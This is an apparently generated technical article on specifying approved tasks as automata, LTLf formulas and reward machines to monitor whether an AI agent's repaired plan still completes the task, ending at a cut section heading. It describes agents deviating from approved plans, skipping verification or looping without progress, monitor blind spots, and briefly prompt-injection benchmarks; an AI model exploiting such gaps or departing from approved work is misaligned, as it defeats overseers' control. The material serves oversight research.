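# Automaton-based task specifications for checking that an agent's repaired plan still advances the approved task

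## Approved tasks, repaired plans and the automata that track them

An automaton-based task specification describes a task as a finite automaton, with a small fixed set of states, rules for moving between them when particular events happen, and at least one state that means the task is done. Engineers have long used such automata to check running software, and they can also be used to check AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a job and carries it out by running commands, editing files or operating a browser. Agents often have to change their plans partway through. The person who approved the original task can use an automaton built from it to check whether the changed plan still leads to the result they wanted.

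### What an overseer approves

The overseer is the person or body that approved the task and can approve changes to it. In coding tools, for example, the overseer is the developer. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each have a plan mode, in which the agent explores the code, drafts a plan and waits for the developer's agreement before it edits anything. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) distinguishes the developer's request, which describes the change the developer wants, from the agent's plan, which describes how the agent will make it.

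An approval therefore covers both a result and a route to it, and the overseer may care more about one than the other. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them straight through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. The sample is small and drawn from the researchers' own networks, but the interviews suggest that an approved plan is weak evidence that the overseer wanted every step carried out exactly as written.

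Agents also follow plans loosely. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real code repositories. Its standard plan has four phases: explore the code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. The prompt includes this plan as advice, but nothing enforces it. The agent usually skipped reproduction when running GPT-5 mini, and with DeepSeek-V3 it often left phases out or did them in the wrong order.

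### How a plan fails and what a repair changes

An agent that follows its plan faithfully will sometimes find that the plan no longer works. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) gives two causes: the world differs from what the planner expected, or the goals change. Only the first leaves the approved task unchanged, so it is the case that matters here. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies it with agents that plan travel. A traveller accepts an itinerary, then an airline cancels a flight or a hotel becomes unavailable. The agent may change the itinerary, but it may not quietly relax the traveller's request to make the problem solvable. If no itinerary can meet the request, the correct answer is to report that.

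Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, distinguishes three responses to a broken plan. Repair keeps the plan's structure and replaces what broke, replanning starts afresh, and abandonment gives up the goal or hands the problem to a human. To an overseer, repair and replanning both produce a changed list of remaining steps, so either result can be called a "repaired plan". The change can spread well beyond the failed step, because the agent must recheck every later step that relied on it. Tewari calculates that when a random step breaks in a plan that forms a single chain of n steps, the agent must revisit (n + 1)/2 steps on average, including the broken one.

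For example, a company wants to move its customer records to a new database. The overseer approves the task with four ordered milestones: a backup is confirmed, the copy finishes, the copy is checked against the original, and live traffic switches to the new database. The agent's plan is more specific, naming a backup command, a copying tool, a comparison script and a configuration change. The backup succeeds, but the copying tool crashes twice with the same error.

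Each step in the plan depends on the one before it, and the copy is the first of the three remaining steps, so its failure affects all three. The agent could export the records to files and load those into the new database, or write its own script to copy them in batches. It could also debug the copying tool or run it again.

### A repair that breaks no rule and never finishes

Suppose the company checks each of the agent's actions against a list of safety constraints: never delete anything from the old database, never send customer data outside the company's network, and never switch traffic before verification. The agent keeps rerunning the copying tool, waiting a minute between attempts, and gets the same error every time. Every retry passes the check because it violates none of the constraints, but the company never gets its new database.

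Real agents do get into this state. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. The scanner reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. One project's program kept calling the model as long as the model's replies included web search requests, and added to the message history each time. The scan covered only loops visible in the code and left out agents that keep trying different actions without making progress, so the problem is probably more common than these figures suggest.

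In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,623 Reddit reports of agent failures into 23 categories. The largest category, with 15.4% of reports, was agents running on without meaningful progress. Another 11.5% described agents departing from the expected or approved course of work. These shares of complaints are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the ranking of failures on Reddit did not correlate with how many users had encountered them.

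An overseer may be slow to notice that an agent is no longer advancing its task. In the formative research for *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, participants had trouble telling whether the agent was making progress. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), eight of the twelve people who used a browser agent wanted to leave it running while they did other things. Many found the log of its actions too wordy and repetitive to review when they came back.

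The usual remedy for an agent that never finishes is to limit repetition. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that compares each tool call with the 20 most recent ones, which its developers added after they saw agents repeatedly call the same tool with identical arguments. Such limits are worth having because they save money and time, but they only make the agent stop. The task is still unfinished, and the records are still in the old database.

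### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give a precise account of what the list of constraints leaves out. They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeating forever if the program stops. A property is the set of sequences that count as acceptable.

A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, every execution that violates a safety property reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. A finite record is therefore enough to prove the violation. "Never switch traffic before verification" is a safety property because once traffic has moved to an unverified copy, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

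A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. By definition, every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. "Traffic eventually switches to the new database" is a liveness property because, even after ten thousand failed retries, the agent could still change its method and finish. No finite record can therefore prove that such a property has been violated. "Switched by Friday" is a safety property because it has a deadline, and by Saturday the record shows whether the switch happened in time.

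Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. When their construction is applied to the records task, the safety half is the smallest safety property that contains the task, and it admits every execution in which no milestone comes out of turn. The liveness half excludes exactly those executions that keep the order but never reach the end, such as the endless retry or an agent that stops for good after the backup. Both of these satisfy the safety half, so a longer list of prohibitions will not catch them unless it includes something like a deadline.

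### The records task as an automaton

To follow a task through both halves, a program needs a simpler view of the agent's work than the raw stream of commands, outputs and messages. An event is a yes-or-no fact that matters to the task. The records task has four events: b (backup confirmed), c (copy finished), v (copy verified) and s (traffic switched). A labeller, either ordinary code or a language model, labels each step of the agent's activity with the events that hold at that step. The trace is the sequence of labelled steps so far. In the records task, no step has more than one event, and most have none.

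The task automaton has six states. It stays in the start state until b moves it to "backed up". From there c moves it to "copied", v to "verified" and s to "done". "Done" is the accepting state, which means the agent has completed the approved task. A step with no event leaves the automaton where it is, and so does a repeat of an earlier event, such as a second backup. Any event that arrives before its turn moves the automaton to the sixth state, a trap it cannot leave. The monitor is the program that feeds the trace into the automaton and reports the automaton's current state.

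While the agent looks up passwords and checks disk space, the automaton stays in the start state. When the backup completes, the automaton moves to "backed up". Then the copying tool crashes. A crash is not one of the four events, so the automaton stays in "backed up" no matter how many times the agent retries.

If the agent exports the records to files and loads them instead, dozens of steps may pass with no event. Once all the records have arrived, the labeller emits c and the automaton moves to "copied", just as it would have if the original tool had worked, because nothing in the automaton refers to the tool. If the agent, having lost time, then skips the check and switches the traffic, s arrives before v and the automaton enters the trap state. The overseer may accept this, but the agent can no longer complete the task as approved.

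The automaton's state records which milestones the run has passed and which remain, but not how long each one took or how it was reached. The state is also only as accurate as the labeller, so if the labeller emits the event c for a half-finished copy, the automaton still advances.

### Where the tools came from

The language behind such specifications goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977). Most earlier work on program correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute a result and stop. An operating system normally keeps running, so it is correct if it responds properly for as long as it runs. Pnueli reduced correctness to two ideas. Invariance means that a property holds throughout an execution. Eventuality, which Pnueli called the "second and even more important concept", means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow at some later time, as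 when a user's request eventually gets an answer. To reason about both, Pnueli adapted a logic of tenses that philosophers had studied. Leslie Lamport introduced the terms safety and liveness in the same year. Linear temporal logic, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", grew out of Pnueli's work, and a later variant, LTLf, suits tasks that should end.

Pnueli wanted to prove facts about every possible execution of a program. Runtime verification checks a single execution against a formula as it happens, often using an automaton. Businesses have used this method to monitor their processes. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. A language model labels the events, and a formal procedure tracks their pattern over time. Small labelling models used this way matched or beat much stronger models that judged the whole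 record unaided, and unaided models became less accurate as related events moved further apart. The experiments mostly concern broken constraints, so they support this division of labour more directly than they support its use for tracking whether a task gets done.

Reward machines came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed them in 2018 and gave a fuller account in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events and outputs a reward with each transition. In the paper's running example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. Picking up the coffee moves the machine from its first state to its second, and reaching the office from there ends the task with a reward of 1. Stepping on a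 decoration in either state ends the task with no reward, so the machine encodes both the goal and the prohibition. Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted to speed up learning by showing the learner how the task divides into stages. An overseer can use the same stages to track the progress of an agent that has finished learning.

### Plan steps and task milestones

Monitoring an agent's plan is a much older practice than monitoring its task. In the lecture notes *Planning and acting in the real world*, Lascarides distinguishes action monitoring, which checks whether the next action is feasible, from plan monitoring, which checks whether the rest of the plan is. Both are good ways to discover that a plan has failed, but neither helps much once the agent has replaced the plan they check against. The agent had good reason to abandon the old plan, and the overseer has not approved the new one.

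Measuring how closely the new plan resembles the old one does not solve this. In the travel experiments of Yuan and colleagues, one method replanned each trip from scratch. With the best of three language models, it produced a valid itinerary in 96% of the cases where one existed, but preserved only about 65% of the accepted bookings and activities. A method that repaired the existing plan produced valid itineraries about as often and preserved nearly 93%. A monitor that scored resemblance would have marked down thousands of changes in itineraries that met all the traveller's requirements. It can also give a high score to a bad plan. A repaired plan for the records task that drops only the verification keeps three of the four original steps but leads into the trap.

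Tewari penalizes each change to a plan because overseers may have approved the plan and other people may be relying on it, and a plan that changes less takes less work to review again. These are reasons to prefer the smaller of two adequate repairs, but whether a repair is adequate depends on the milestones.

Research on automated planning explains why milestones survive a repair. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that solves a given problem. If a repaired plan solves the problem, the work already done and the new steps together must pass through the same landmarks as the original plan. Which facts are landmarks depends on how the overseer states the problem. A database can be copied without being backed up first, so the backup would not be a landmark if the only goal were to move traffic to the new database.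 The backup is a landmark here because the overseer asked for it, so the milestones have to come from the approved task.

The wording of an event matters for the same reason. "Copy finished" is true no matter how the records were copied. "The copying tool exited without an error" describes a step of the original plan, though it can be mistaken for a milestone. An automaton built on it would stay in the "backed up" state even if the agent moved every record by another route.

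## Writing the approved task as a formula or a reward machine

A monitor can only track a task that is written down exactly. Two common notations are LTLf formulas and reward machines. A formula in LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for finite traces, lists conditions that the whole run must meet, and software converts it into an automaton. A reward machine is already an automaton, with a reward on every transition, and its writer can draw it state by state. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls the first kind of description declarative, because it covers what should happen, and the second procedural.

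### The operators of LTLf

Recent work on monitoring agents takes its definition of LTLf from De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). A trace has steps numbered from 0 to some last step, and each step carries the set of events that hold there. Formulas combine the names of events with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and two temporal operators:

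- X φ ("next") is true at a step if another step follows it and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at a step if ψ is true at that step or some later one, and φ is true at every step from the current one up to, but not including, the step where ψ is true.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Most task specifications use three abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and means that φ holds now or at some later step. G φ ("always") stands for ¬F ¬φ, and means that φ holds from now to the end. φ W ψ ("weak until") stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, and means that φ holds until ψ does, or to the end if ψ never does.

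Some formulas have a different meaning on finite traces. For a server that never stops, "G F healthy" requires the server to keep returning to a healthy state. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it requires only that the last step be healthy, because a healthy last step satisfies "eventually" for every step before it. "F G healthy" reduces to the same condition. A writer who copies such a formula from a server's specification into a task's may therefore get a much weaker requirement than intended. Conditional formulas are not weakened in this way. For example, "G (complaint → F reply)" still means that every complaint gets a reply before the work ends.

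### Three constraints and one obligation

In LTLf, the records task is

(¬c W b) ∧ (¬v W c) ∧ (¬s W v) ∧ F s

Under the first three parts, a copy cannot finish until a backup is confirmed, verification cannot happen until a copy has finished, and traffic cannot switch until verification has happened. Each part is a safety property, so a single event out of order violates it permanently.

F s is the only part of the formula that requires an event to happen before the task ends. The formula needs no separate F b, F c or F v, because traffic may not switch without an earlier verification, which requires an earlier copy, which requires an earlier backup. Every trace that satisfies the formula therefore contains all four events. Over infinite executions, F s is a liveness property, so no finite record can refute it. In LTLf the trace is finite, and F s is either true or false when it ends. Someone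 therefore has to decide whether a time limit, the agent's announcement or the overseer's decision marks the end of the task.

In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) split their specifications in the same way. Their system checks an agent's tool calls against a company's written procedures, such as a travel manual that requires a distance check before any booking. They write that rule with a weak until. An agent could obey it by checking the distance and then stopping, so they add an obligation that a booking eventually succeeds. The agent may not declare itself finished until that obligation is met. In practice, agents working without the system often never booked anything.

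The strong until, U, could replace W here because F s already forces the backup to happen. But ¬c U b itself requires b to happen eventually, which adds a requirement to an ordering rule where it is easy to miss. W makes it easier for the writer to see which part of the formula requires the agent to act.

Nested F operators are another way to require an order. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) uses them for a game task in which the player collects wood and iron in either order and then uses a factory. For the records task, the nested formula would be F (b ∧ F (c ∧ F (v ∧ F s))). A trace satisfies it if the four events occur in order, even if the agent had switched traffic to an empty database earlier. This is acceptable for steps that do no harm when they come too soon, such as a practice verification. Switching customers to unverified data does harm, so the records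 task uses W.

### Deriving the six states

The states of the task automaton correspond to what is left of the formula as the trace goes on. After each step, the monitor rewrites every part. F s becomes true if s occurred and otherwise stays as it is. ¬c W b becomes true if b occurred, becomes false if c occurred without b, and otherwise stays. The other two ordering constraints follow the same pattern. Starting from the full formula, with at most one event per step, this procedure produces only six different remainders:

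| State | What remains of the formula | b | c | v | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | all four parts | q1 | trap | trap | trap |
| q1 (backed up) | (¬v W c) ∧ (¬s W v) ∧ F s | q1 | q2 | trap | trap |
| q2 (copied) | (¬s W v) ∧ F s | q2 | q2 | q3 | trap |
| q3 (verified) | F s | q3 | q3 | q3 | q4 |
| q4 (done) | true | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 |
| trap | false | trap | trap | trap | trap |

A step with no event leaves the state unchanged. If a weak until remains when the trace ends, it counts as satisfied because the forbidden event never occurred. A remaining F s counts as failed, so q4 is the only accepting state. The table also shows a flaw in the formula. A second copy in q3 leaves the automaton in q3, even though nobody has verified the new copy.

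If F s is deleted, no obligation is left. The remainder after verification is then "true", so q3 and q4 merge. This leaves five states, all accepting except the trap. An agent that does nothing satisfies this specification at every step, and so does the agent that reruns a broken copying tool all night.

### The reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over a set P of events as a tuple ⟨U, u0, T, δu, δr⟩ (they write F for the terminal states, but here T leaves F free for "eventually"). Its parts are:

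- U, a finite set of states, and u0, the initial one
- T, a set of terminal states outside U, which end the run
- δu: U × 2^P → U ∪ T, which takes the current state and the set of events at this step and gives the next state
- δr: U × 2^P → ℝ, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number, the reward.

In the general version, the machine outputs a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on what the agent did.

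For the records task, U is {q0, q1, q2, q3}, u0 is q0, and T contains q4 and the trap. The table above gives δu. The reward is 1 when s arrives in q3 and 0 otherwise. Both q4 and the trap end the run, but T does not mark which of them is success. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) names an accepting and a rejecting state in its tuple, which makes it easier for an overseer to tell whether a run succeeded.

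Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, their slides on reward machines, call a machine of this kind a task-completion reward machine. Theirs also gives a reward of minus infinity for entering a terminal state that is not accepting. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, list three reward schedules that can be used with the same states. The first gives a reward only at completion, the second gives 1 for every move to a new state, and the third gives a reward that depends on the distance to the accepting state. Under the second, the running total is the number of milestones reached, from 0 to 4 in the records task. The machines in that paper have no rejecting state. If a machine has a trap state, the writer has to exclude the move into it from the reward, or a premature switch would earn a point.

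### From formula to machine

Software can produce the automaton from the formula, and the reward machine from the automaton. De Giacomo and Vardi first build an alternating automaton, which can follow several branches at once and require all of them to succeed. Its states are pieces of the formula, so its size grows in proportion to the formula's length. Standard methods then turn it into a deterministic automaton. In the worst case, the size of this automaton is doubly exponential in the formula's length, although short task formulas rarely come near that.

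Camacho and colleagues add the rewards by having the writer supply pairs, each with a reward r and a formula φ. Software compiles each formula to its own automaton. The reward machine runs all the automata in parallel and, at each step, gives the reward for every automaton that lands in an accepting state. They prove that this machine gives exactly the rewards the pairs prescribe, and that its number of states is at most the product of the automata's sizes.

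Because the machine gives a reward after every step, the writer has to be careful with a task that stays done. The records automaton never leaves q4, so a machine built this way would repeat the reward at every step after the switch. Camacho and colleagues avoid this in a coffee-delivery example by adding a clause that lets the robot, once it has the coffee, reach the office only at the final step. Making q4 terminal has the same effect. Leaving out F s would make the mistake worse, because the machine would reward the agent for every step of doing nothing.

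The writer also has to decide whether to compile the four parts together or separately. Compiling them together gives a machine with six states. If they are compiled separately, each ordering constraint needs three states (pending, satisfied, broken) and F s needs two, so their product has at most 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 states, of which 21 can occur. The product distinguishes a premature copy from a premature switch, while in the six-state machine both lead to the same trap. An overseer deciding how to respond to a violation will want to know which rule the agent broke. The monitor can keep that detail with little overhead by running the four small automata side by side, without building the product.

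A short chain of milestones is easy to draw by hand, and an overseer can check the drawing by tracing its transitions. Drawing gets harder when rules apply at every stage. "Never switch during business hours" adds one conjunct to a formula, but in a drawing it changes the transitions out of every live state, and if the writer forgets a state, the rule isn't enforced there. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) describes specification by hand as labour-intensive and prone to errors. For an important task, a writer can both draw the automaton and write the formula, then use a program to check whether the drawn automaton and the one compiled from the formula accept the same traces. Language models can draft either version from the overseer's own words, but someone must then check the translation.

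### Choosing the milestones

The most important decision is what the events describe. If the copying event is defined as a use of the original tool, it never occurs once the agent drops that tool, and the automaton stays in q1. When the agent then verifies a copy made another way, v occurs out of order and the automaton enters the trap state, even though the repair is good.

The opposite mistake is to write only F s. The automaton then has two states, done and not done. It accepts every repair that ends with a switch, even one with no backup, and it stays in the "not done" state until the switch, so it doesn't register any earlier progress.

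A useful test for a candidate milestone is whether the overseer would refuse a finished job that lacked it. By this test, a confirmed backup qualifies as a milestone, but "records exported to files" does not. When two milestones are far apart, the writer can add a halfway point that every method has to pass. For example, "half the records have arrived" splits the copying stage without favouring any tool.

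Anand and colleagues also use separate events for attempting a step and succeeding at it. Their ordering rules forbid a premature attempt to book, while only a confirmed booking fulfills the obligation. In the records task, the writer could likewise forbid any command that switches traffic before verification and still require the confirmed switch at the end. The short formula uses a single event s for both purposes, so the monitor detects a premature switch only after it has happened.

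### Alternative routes

Sometimes the overseer would accept either of two milestones. If a snapshot from the hosting company (event h) is an acceptable substitute for a backup, the first constraint becomes ¬c W (b ∨ h). The automaton gains a second transition from q0 to q1 but no new state. Anand and colleagues treat travel this way, so either a confirmed train booking or a confirmed flight fulfils the obligation. Routes through the task that differ in several milestones need separate branches that meet again later.

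A task can also leave the order free. In one of Alechina and Logan's examples, a robot must collect coffee and mail in either order and then go to the office. The machine needs four live states before the robot reaches the office, for neither item, coffee only, mail only and both. In general, n milestones in any order need 2^n states, one for each subset the agent may have finished. The extra states are worthwhile where the overseer has no preference about the order, since a needless constraint would send harmless repairs into the trap state.

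A program can also generate the machine from plans. Alechina and Logan describe two such methods. One converts a single plan into a reward machine, which is a poor basis for judging repairs because a repaired plan differs from the original. The other builds a "maximally permissive" machine from all the partially ordered plans (those that fix the order of steps only where it matters) in a model of the problem. This machine allows every route in the model, but it does not allow a method that the model's author did not think of, such as a batch script the agent writes itself.

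### One copy of the events per region

Suppose the company has customers in Europe, North America and Asia, and the agent moves one region at a time. If a single event c marks a finished copy in any region, the automaton reaches q3 once the European copy is finished and verified, and the agent can then switch all traffic with two regions still uncopied. The writer therefore needs a separate set of events for each region.

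Anand and colleagues do this by attaching the details to each event, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested existing benchmarks against five general rules that each require an approval before some class of risky action. It similarly concluded that such rules are precise only if they tie an approval to the specific object it covers.

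If each region also has its own switch, one automaton for all three would need 5³ = 125 live states and a trap. Three copies of the six-state automaton can track the same task with 18 states in total, and the task is done when all three are in q4. The list of regions should come from the approval, because a monitor that starts a copy only when the agent first touches a region will never require work on a region the agent forgets.

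### Counting

A finite automaton can count only up to a limit fixed in advance. It can enforce "at most three restarts of the copying tool" with a few extra states. But if an agent may export records to any number of files, the automaton can't check that the agent then loads the same number. An automaton with 50 states that reads more than 50 exports must have been in the same state after two different numbers of files, so it can't distinguish those two cases afterward.

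Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add counters to reward machines to handle such tasks. Each transition depends on the current state, the events at that step and whether each counter is zero. It moves the machine to a new state, adds a fixed integer to each counter and outputs a reward function. In their example, the agent must see the letter A some number of times, then B once, then C exactly as often as it saw A. No reward machine can express this task for every possible number of As. Their automaton needs only two working states and one counter, which goes up with each A and down with each C. In the records task, the counter would go up with each exported file and down with each loaded one. Ordinary reward machines are the special case in which the counters never change.

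The extra power makes monitoring harder. Bester and colleagues note that a machine with two counters can imitate any computer program. No general procedure can therefore decide whether such a machine is in a trap, a state from which it cannot reach an accepting state. For an ordinary automaton, a simple graph search can decide this.

For most approved tasks, counting outside the automaton is enough. The labeller counts the loaded files and emits one event, "every exported file is loaded", when the count matches the number exported. This keeps the automaton small, but its state no longer shows how many files are left.

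### What finite automata cannot express

The best-known limit is that a reward machine cannot do open-ended counting. More generally, Toro Icarte and colleagues state that a reward machine can distinguish histories only by a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. Someone writing a task specification may run into several other limits.

Automata that read finite traces cannot check a task that never ends. For example, "Keep the two databases identical for as long as the company exists" has no last step at which to decide whether the agent succeeded. The overseer can approve it as a series of tasks, one for each week, or use automata that read infinite traces.

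An overseer may also want the agent to be able to return to the old database at any moment. De Giacomo and Vardi explain that logics of this family describe the runs that actually happen, so they cannot express that an action is possible. The nearest substitute is to require evidence before the switch, such as the event "a test of the return procedure succeeded".

LTLf is also less expressive than the automata it compiles to. Suppose a main and a standby database swap roles at every failover, and the task must end with the original one in charge, so the number of failovers must be even. A two-state automaton can check this, but no LTLf formula about the failover event alone can. De Giacomo and Vardi proposed LDLf, which adds regular expressions. Smith and Vardi (2025) report in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that checking whether a formula can be satisfied belongs to the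 same complexity class in both logics. The writer could also stay with LTLf by adding an event for "the original database is in charge" and requiring it at the last step.

### Assumptions and guarantees

An agent cannot finish the records task if the company shuts down the old database halfway through. The formula doesn't account for this, so F s fails at the end of the session, just as it would for an agent that made no effort. Engineers handle such cases with contracts, which pair a guarantee with an assumption about the environment. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents in a system called ContrAgent. Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the company's published software for enforcing contracts on agents.

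A contract in ContrAgent consists of a set of events, an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption and guarantee are written in LTLf. The events are fixed tests of tool calls, their arguments and results, permissions and running totals, so the monitor doesn't need a language model to check them. The totals are kept outside the automaton, which receives only the result of a comparison such as "at most two transfers". In one of the paper's examples, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

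At every step, each contract has one of three verdicts. IDLE means the environment has permanently broken the assumption, so the contract no longer binds the agent. FAIL means the agent has permanently broken the guarantee while the assumption could still hold. ACTIVE covers everything else. An ACTIVE contract may have unmet obligations. For example, endlessly retrying the copying tool would keep the records contract ACTIVE all night. ContrAgent therefore checks again when the session ends. It reminds the agent of each pending obligation, and the verdict becomes FAIL if the agent still does not act.

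The writer has to choose assumptions sparingly. If the records contract assumed that the copying tool works, the first crash would make the contract IDLE, and the agent would no longer have to repair anything. "The old database stays readable" is a better assumption, because if it fails, the agent has reason to go back to the overseer. Even this assumption should apply only to F s. Once its assumption is broken, a contract counts as satisfied whatever the agent does next, including switching traffic to an unverified copy, so the three ordering constraints should go in a separate contract with no assumption.

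Xiao and colleagues evaluated ContrAgent on four benchmarks. The most relevant is SOPBench, in which an agent handles customer requests under written procedures in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks on which the forbidden action does not go through. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, the averages were:

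| Condition | Success | Safety | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, safety under ContrAgent stayed at 98% but success fell to 68%, because the contracts can stop a poor agent from breaking rules without making it better at the task.

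Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. ContrAgent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%, using the benchmark's own record of which recipients and targets were legitimate. A version with contracts drawn from the attacks themselves cut the share to 1.7%, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks. R-Judge tests whether an evaluator can spot unsafe behaviour in 571 records of agents at work. ContrAgent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.8%, against about 89% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model as its judge, scored higher than ContrAgent.

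The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, scores customer-service agents on the final state of a database. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the right state on all four attempts in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but in every one of those tasks it broke a procedural rule on at least one attempt. Most of these failures came from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks in which all four attempts were correct and broke no rules rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three fields. A specification that contains every line of a policy document can thus fail nearly all of an agent's work over a rule that the overseer may hardly care about.

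Contracts can also miss violations because they omit rules. The contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs with a violation. Correcting every error in the most influential event raised this only to 75.4%, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to rules that the contracts did not cover.

These experiments mostly measure whether agents follow rules, and none tracks a repaired plan to completion. One SOPBench result is relevant to unfinished work, though. In healthcare, success fell from 90% to 83% under ContrAgent. The agent received a message that its call had been blocked and was free to try again, but did not retry.

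## Translating the overseer's words and checking the translation

Overseers approve tasks in ordinary language, and few of them can write temporal logic. Another person or, often, a language model has to turn the approved words into a formula or a reward machine. The overseer then needs to check whether the result matches what they meant. Language models translate many short requirements correctly, but most of their mistakes are valid formulas that look reasonable. In experiments, people have often failed to notice when a formula was wrong. A more promising check is to show the overseer example runs and ask which they would accept.

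### From words to an automaton

Suppose the overseer of the records task writes: "Move the customer records to the new database. Back them up first, and verify the copy before switching traffic." The translation can proceed in five steps:

1. List the events that the words refer to, with a one-line definition of each.
2. Draft a formula for each clause, and let a program join the formulas with "and".
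3. Compile the result into an automaton and generate example traces, some that it accepts and some that it rejects.
4. Describe each trace to the overseer in plain words and ask whether they would accept that run as the finished task.
5. Where the overseer's answer differs from the automaton's, revise the formula. Then rerun every trace the overseer has judged so far.

Language models are good at finding the events a formula refers to, but worse at combining them correctly. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model found 98.5% of the basic facts the formulas needed, but produced a correct formula for only 49 of the requirements. In the paper's own system, Req2LTL, the model only breaks each requirement into a tree of nested conditions, and fixed rules turn the tree into a formula.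 Req2LTL was right on 88.4% of the aerospace requirements.

Defining the events well is harder. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, judged 450 generated formulas by hand and counted 29 cases of badly formulated events. The models often packed several conditions into one event, or created one event for a fact and another for its opposite. If the records task had separate events for "copy verified" and "copy not verified", the labeller could report both at once. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest settling the events before the model writes the formula, so the overseer can check a short list of definitions first.

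A program should join the translated requirements in step 2, because models sometimes get even that wrong. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps small language models write LTL. In one test, the system translated three requirements correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". The system also runs a solver that looks for contradictions between requirements. When the model mistranslated "no request shall be granted" as "no request is ever made", the solver found a conflict with another requirement that some request will be made. But a wrong formula that is consistent with all the others passes this check, so the overseer still needs to see example traces.

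### One sentence, two formulas

"Verify the copy before switching traffic" is ambiguous in a way that is easy to miss. The records task translates it as ¬s W v, which allows a switch after a single verification, even if the agent has copied the records again since. But the overseer may have meant that the agent must verify whichever copy it switches to. That takes a longer formula:

(¬s W v) ∧ G (c → (¬s W v))

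The added part means that after every copy, traffic may not switch until another verification. The original ¬s W v has to stay because the added part has no effect until a copy finishes. Without the original, the agent could back up the records and switch traffic to an empty database.

The table shows what the specification for the whole task does with five runs, depending on which formula it contains:

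| Trace | What the agent does | Short formula | Longer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, v, s | follows the approved order | accepts | accepts |
| b, c, s | switches without verifying | rejects | rejects |
| b, c, v | stops before switching | rejects | rejects |
| b, c, v, c, s | copies again after verifying, then switches | accepts | rejects |
| b, c, v, c, v, s | verifies both copies | accepts | accepts |

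Only the trace b, c, v, c, s separates the two formulas. Such a run could easily happen during a repair, for example if the agent verifies the copy, notices that customers have since added records, copies everything again and switches.

If the overseer rejects this run, the writer adopts the longer formula. As long as the monitor stops at the first permitted switch, the automaton still has six states, and only one transition changes. A copy that finishes in the "verified" state now moves the automaton back to "copied", which fixes the flaw in the original.

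### Choosing the traces

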